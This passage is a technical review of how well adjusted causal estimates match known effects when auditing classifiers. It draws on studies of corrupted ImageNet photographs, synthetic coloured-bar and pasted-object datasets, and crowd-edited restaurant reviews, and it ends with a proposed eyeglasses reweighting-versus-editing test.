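Once an auditor has decided which image change to measure, an estimate of its effect from unaltered images can be right or wrong. Checking the estimate requires knowing the effect by other means, either by building the data or by changing the images and rerunning the model. The most direct check of adjusted differences so far concerns noise, blur and contrast.

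### Corrupted photographs

*Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) starts from a graph of how an image is produced. In dim light, a photographer can lengthen the exposure, open the aperture or raise the sensor's sensitivity, but these cause motion blur, shallow focus or noise, respectively. The graph therefore has arrows from lighting to the camera settings, and from both lighting and settings to the image. The aim is to estimate the causal effect of changing a factor V from 0 to 1 on M, which is 1 when a classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong.

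The researchers use the graph to work out which other factors, W, they have to adjust for. They don't reweight. They train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict M from V and W. They then predict M twice for each of the n images, once with V set to 1 and once with V set to 0, and average the differences:

(1/n) Σᵢ [μ(wᵢ, 1) − μ(wᵢ, 0)]

If the forest returned the mean accuracy for each combination of V and W, this would equal the adjusted difference, because averaging over images gives each combination w the weight P(w). The study therefore tests the adjusted difference, calculated with a regression instead of weights.

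The researchers corrupted photographs themselves so that they would know the true effects. They drew ten random graphs, each with five of ten corruptions and a 50% chance of an arrow between any two. An arrow means that the severity of one corruption influences the severity of another. For each graph, they took the 50,000 validation photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, drew a severity of 0, 1 or 2 for each corruption and applied the corruptions one after another. To measure a corruption's true effect, they set its severity to 0 in every photograph and then to 1, redrew the other severities and compared the accuracy of three standard classifiers trained without corrupted images.

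The table shows the effects for one graph, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Corruption | ConvNeXt-B, true | ConvNeXt-B, estimated | ResNet50, true | ResNet50, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | −22.5 | −21.8 | −27.2 | −26.2 |
| Gaussian blur | −2.4 | −2.1 | −4.8 | −3.7 |
| Gaussian noise | −4.9 | −4.2 | −5.9 | −5.1 |
| Impulse noise | −12.5 | −9.8 | −12.4 | −12.1 |
| Pixelation | −2.4 | −1.9 | −3.9 | −4.1 |

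Over all ten graphs, the average error was 0.91 points for ConvNeXt-B, 0.76 for ResNet50 and 0.79 for the third classifier, Swin-B. The largest error was about 2.9 points. For ConvNeXt-B, the true effects averaged about −7 points, so a typical error was about an eighth of a typical effect. Small effects are harder to judge. In one graph, brightness changed each classifier's accuracy by less than 0.7 points, but the estimates were between −1.4 and −2.0 points, so an auditor checking only whether brightness mattered could have reached the wrong conclusion.

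These are total effects, since changing one corruption also changes those that depend on it. They vary with the setting. Impulse noise lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 29.1 points on its own but by only 6.3 to 12.5 points within the graphs, probably because the other corruptions had already made the network misclassify many of the photographs.

### How hard the test was

Drenkow and colleagues don't report raw differences, so we can't see directly how much the adjustment helped. Another of their experiments, which repeated the analysis with wrong graphs, suggests that it helped only a little. If a graph lacks an arrow from blur to noise, the estimate of noise's effect is no longer adjusted for blur, just as if nobody had labelled blur. Random graphs of this kind have five arrows on average, so deleting four removes most of the adjustment, yet doing so raised the average error by only about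 0.4 points. The largest rise for any classifier and graph was 1.6 points, from 1.2 to 2.8. The raw differences were therefore probably close to the truth for most of the graphs.

Adding up to four false arrows made almost no difference. The researchers did not test reversed arrows, which would make the analyst adjust for a consequence of the corruption.

The content of the photographs could not be a hidden confounder either, because the researchers drew the severities without regard to it. A photograph of a dog was as likely to get heavy noise as one of a teapot. The experiment is good evidence that the calculation works when the labels include every confounder, but it can't show whether they do in ordinary photographs.

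The researchers also used Blender, a 3D graphics program, to render scenes for studying networks that outline objects and networks that track motion. They set the lighting, exposure, aperture and number of rendering cycles (which controls noise). They report no true effects to compare with their estimates for these networks, although they could have measured such effects by rendering each scene again with one setting changed. This check would have been useful because the results differ between versions of the paper. In the 2024 version, a network called SPACE was one of the two best at outlining objects and seemed less sensitive to the settings than the other, SPAIR. In the version that Drenkow and colleagues published at a 2026 computer vision conference, SPACE ranks fourth of six, and the estimated effect of lighting on its score is 12.4 points, compared with 3.1 for SPAIR.

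### Why camera settings are easier than faces

Someone who knows how cameras work can list most of what affects exposure or noise. The camera usually stores its settings in the image file, so nobody has to judge them by eye. It's also clear what a longer exposure would mean, because a photographer can choose one. Perceived gender has none of these advantages, and even a person's age can't be changed at will. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) doubt that adjustment can be trusted for attributes of everyday pictures, because an analyst usually can't account for every confounder.

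Camera settings have this problem too. Photographers often open the aperture for portraits, and pictures taken in poor light tend to show bars and streets. An audit of real photographs would have to label such subjects and scenes as well. It would also need the camera settings, which public image collections usually lack. Drenkow and colleagues give this as their reason for simulating the data.

### Coloured bars and pasted objects

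Goyal and colleagues built datasets in which they could precisely change one attribute, to show how misleading raw differences can be. In the first, each image shows a red or green bar, and a network classifies the bar as horizontal or vertical. Recolouring every bar in the test set gives the true effect of colour. In another, they pasted the same cut-out object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. They varied how strongly the attribute correlated with the class and trained a new network for each level of correlation.

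| Data | Share with the attribute in each class | True effect | Raw difference | Generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Bars | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Rooms | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
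| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The raw difference was too large every time. In the first row, it was 0.21 even though the network did not use colour. We would expect about this difference if the test images had the same mix as the training images. With equally many bars of each orientation, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal, so a network that uses only orientation labels 20 percentage points more of the red bars than of the green bars as horizontal.

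The error in the raw difference didn't grow steadily with the correlation. For the rooms it was 0.10 at 60% and 40%, 0.19 at 95% and 5%, and 0.15 at 99% and 1%. Networks trained on more lopsided data relied more on the object, so the true effect rose too, which left less room to overestimate it because the raw difference can't exceed 1. In a third dataset, of coloured handwritten digits, the raw measure was too high by 0.06 to 0.07 at every level of correlation.

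Goyal and colleagues didn't test an adjusted difference, although they could easily have done so with these data. If colour depends only on orientation, balancing on orientation should give the true effect, apart from sampling error. That error could be large in the third row, where only one horizontal bar in a hundred is green.

Their own estimates come from a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that generates images from random numbers together with labels for the class and the attribute. They generated two images from the same random numbers, changing only the attribute label, and compared the classifier's outputs. The resulting estimates were within 0.07 of the true effect in all eight cases (last column). A second version, which starts from a real image and generates only its counterpart, was much less accurate. When the shares were 99% and 1%, its estimates were 0.30 instead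 of 0.58 for the bars and 0.35 instead of 0.69 for the rooms.

The true effect is unknown in the paper's last experiment, which tested whether blond hair changes the output of gender classifiers trained on CelebA. The experiment used edits by StarGAN, a face-editing network, as a substitute. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training data had blond hair, the edits gave an effect of 0.52, the raw difference was 0.75, and the second version of the paper's method gave 0.51. Its agreement with StarGAN isn't very reassuring, because this version missed about half of the effect in similar cases where the truth was known. The StarGAN figure also comes from comparing real pictures with generated ones, so both estimates could be wrong in the same way.

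### Rewritten restaurant reviews

In text, people can make the edits. For *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), paid crowdworkers rewrote restaurant reviews so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned while the rest stayed the same. This turned 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts. Other workers labelled the texts, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the aspect had the intended value.

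The researchers trained language models to predict a review's star rating. The known effect is the change in a model's output between two versions of a review. The researchers compared this effect with several estimates, including a raw difference and two adjusted estimates, matching and regression. Matching uses another unedited review with the four aspect labels the edited version should have. Regression predicts the model's output from the four labels. The table gives the distance between the estimated and actual changes in the probabilities of the five star ratings, so lower is better.

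| Estimate | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Raw difference | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Matching | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Regression | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The regression's error was 8% to 12% lower than that of the raw difference. Matching was slightly better than the raw difference for two models and worse for the other two, but it predicted the direction of the change better for all four.

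This is weaker evidence against balancing than it looks, because the errors are for individual reviews, and the researchers did not evaluate estimates of average effects. Suppose praise for the food raises a model's output by 0.4 for half of the reviews and not at all for the rest. An estimate of 0.2 would then be right on average but wrong for every review. The data would allow a test of averages. Changing the food from bad to good raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and someone could compare this with the adjusted difference among the original reviews.

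A single match is also noisy, because two reviews with the same labels still differ in length, style and detail. Much of this noise should cancel over many pairs. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, treated the same human edits as ground truth and compared estimates from one match with averages over ten. The errors of these estimates, averaged over three distance measures and five language models, were as follows.

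| Source of the comparison text | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Random review with the new value of the aspect | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Match on propensity score | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Match on all the aspect labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Match on a learned measure of similarity | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Edit by a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |

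Using random reviews here is like taking a raw difference, while the other matches adjust for the remaining aspects. Ten random reviews did almost as well as one review chosen by the best matching method, so much of the error for single matches was noise.

Propensity matching did worse than choosing at random. A review usually reveals the value of the aspect, so most propensity scores will be near 0 or 1 and carry little information about the other aspects. Matching on the score probably favours texts that the predictor misclassified, as with the celebrities in the study by Singh and colleagues.

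For the learned measure of similarity, Gat and colleagues trained a network to place reviews close to edited versions of themselves. Its error fell to 0.09 when they added the human edits to the pool of possible matches. The network could find a close match when there was one, but the ordinary reviews seldom contained one.

Edits by language models came much closer to the human edits than any matching among ordinary reviews did. The small model had an advantage because it learned from edits by the same group of crowdworkers who wrote the ground-truth edits.

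Only part of this applies to images. A writer can change "rude waiter" to "friendly waiter" without changing any other word, whereas making a face older changes most of it. The four labels also cover most of what matters in a restaurant review. Abraham and colleagues found that language models kept more than 90% of their advantage over random guessing when limited to information about those four aspects. Forty labels for a face may well leave out more. The problem with propensity scores does seem to apply to images, judging by the celebrity photographs.

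### A fair comparison

None of these four studies compares an adjusted difference for a facial attribute with a known average effect. The portraits and generated grids of Balakrishnan and colleagues don't provide this comparison, because nobody balanced the portraits. A fair test would estimate the same effect twice for the same model, attribute and population, first by reweighting unaltered photographs and then by editing them.

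Eyeglasses would be a good attribute to start with because they are common at most ages and an editor can add or remove them without changing much else in the image. Before running the model, the auditor would choose the labels to balance, calculate the weights and exclude any groups of people who appear only with glasses or only without them. The estimates from reweighting and editing also have to measure the same type of effect. This makes little difference for glasses, but in a test of age, the auditor would balance on grey hair only if the edits left hair colour unchanged.

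The editor would add glasses to the people without them and remove them from the others. The added frames should resemble those in the test set, so that both estimates describe the same kind of glasses. Both versions of each photograph should pass through the editor. Annotators who don't know the model's outputs would then reject failed edits. Rejecting images changes the mix of people, so the auditor would recalculate the weights for those that remain. It is also useful to test an attribute that should have no effect. Goyal and colleagues gave their digits a meaningless random label, and their method correctly found almost no effect (0.003).

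To calculate the intervals, the auditor can resample people with replacement a few thousand times, each time recalculating the weights, both estimates and the difference between them. Resampling people instead of photographs accounts for the similarity between pictures of the same person. The auditor should also decide in advance how large a difference would matter, for example 0.02.

Suppose the raw difference is 0.15, the adjusted difference is 0.06 and the effect measured by editing images is 0.05, with standard errors of 0.015 for the adjusted difference and 0.005 for the edits. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the gap between the adjusted difference and the edit effect is about −0.02 to 0.04. This is consistent with no gap, but also with one larger than 0.02. If outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3, a standard error of 0.015 corresponds to an effective sample of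 800 images in each group. To show agreement within 0.02, the auditor would need about 2,300 in each, even if the two estimates were identical.

The results should include the raw difference. If it was already right, as it may have been for most of the corrupted photographs, the balanced estimate's agreement with the known effect is little evidence that reweighting helped. The auditor should also repeat the test with other attributes and models, since two biases can cancel in a single case.

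Edits can be wrong as well, so a disagreement wouldn't show which estimate to trust. The auditor could get a firmer answer by pasting glasses onto photographs of people without them. Running the model on every photograph with and without the pasted glasses gives the true effect. A second analyst would then receive one version of each photograph, with glasses appearing more often on old people and in front of bookshelves. The analyst would have labels for age but not for bookshelves, and would estimate the effect by reweighting. If bookshelves have the same effect and frequencies as in the earlier example, the estimate should be too high by about 0.06. The auditor could vary the effect and the frequencies to see how strong an unlabelled feature has to be before balancing gives a misleading answer.
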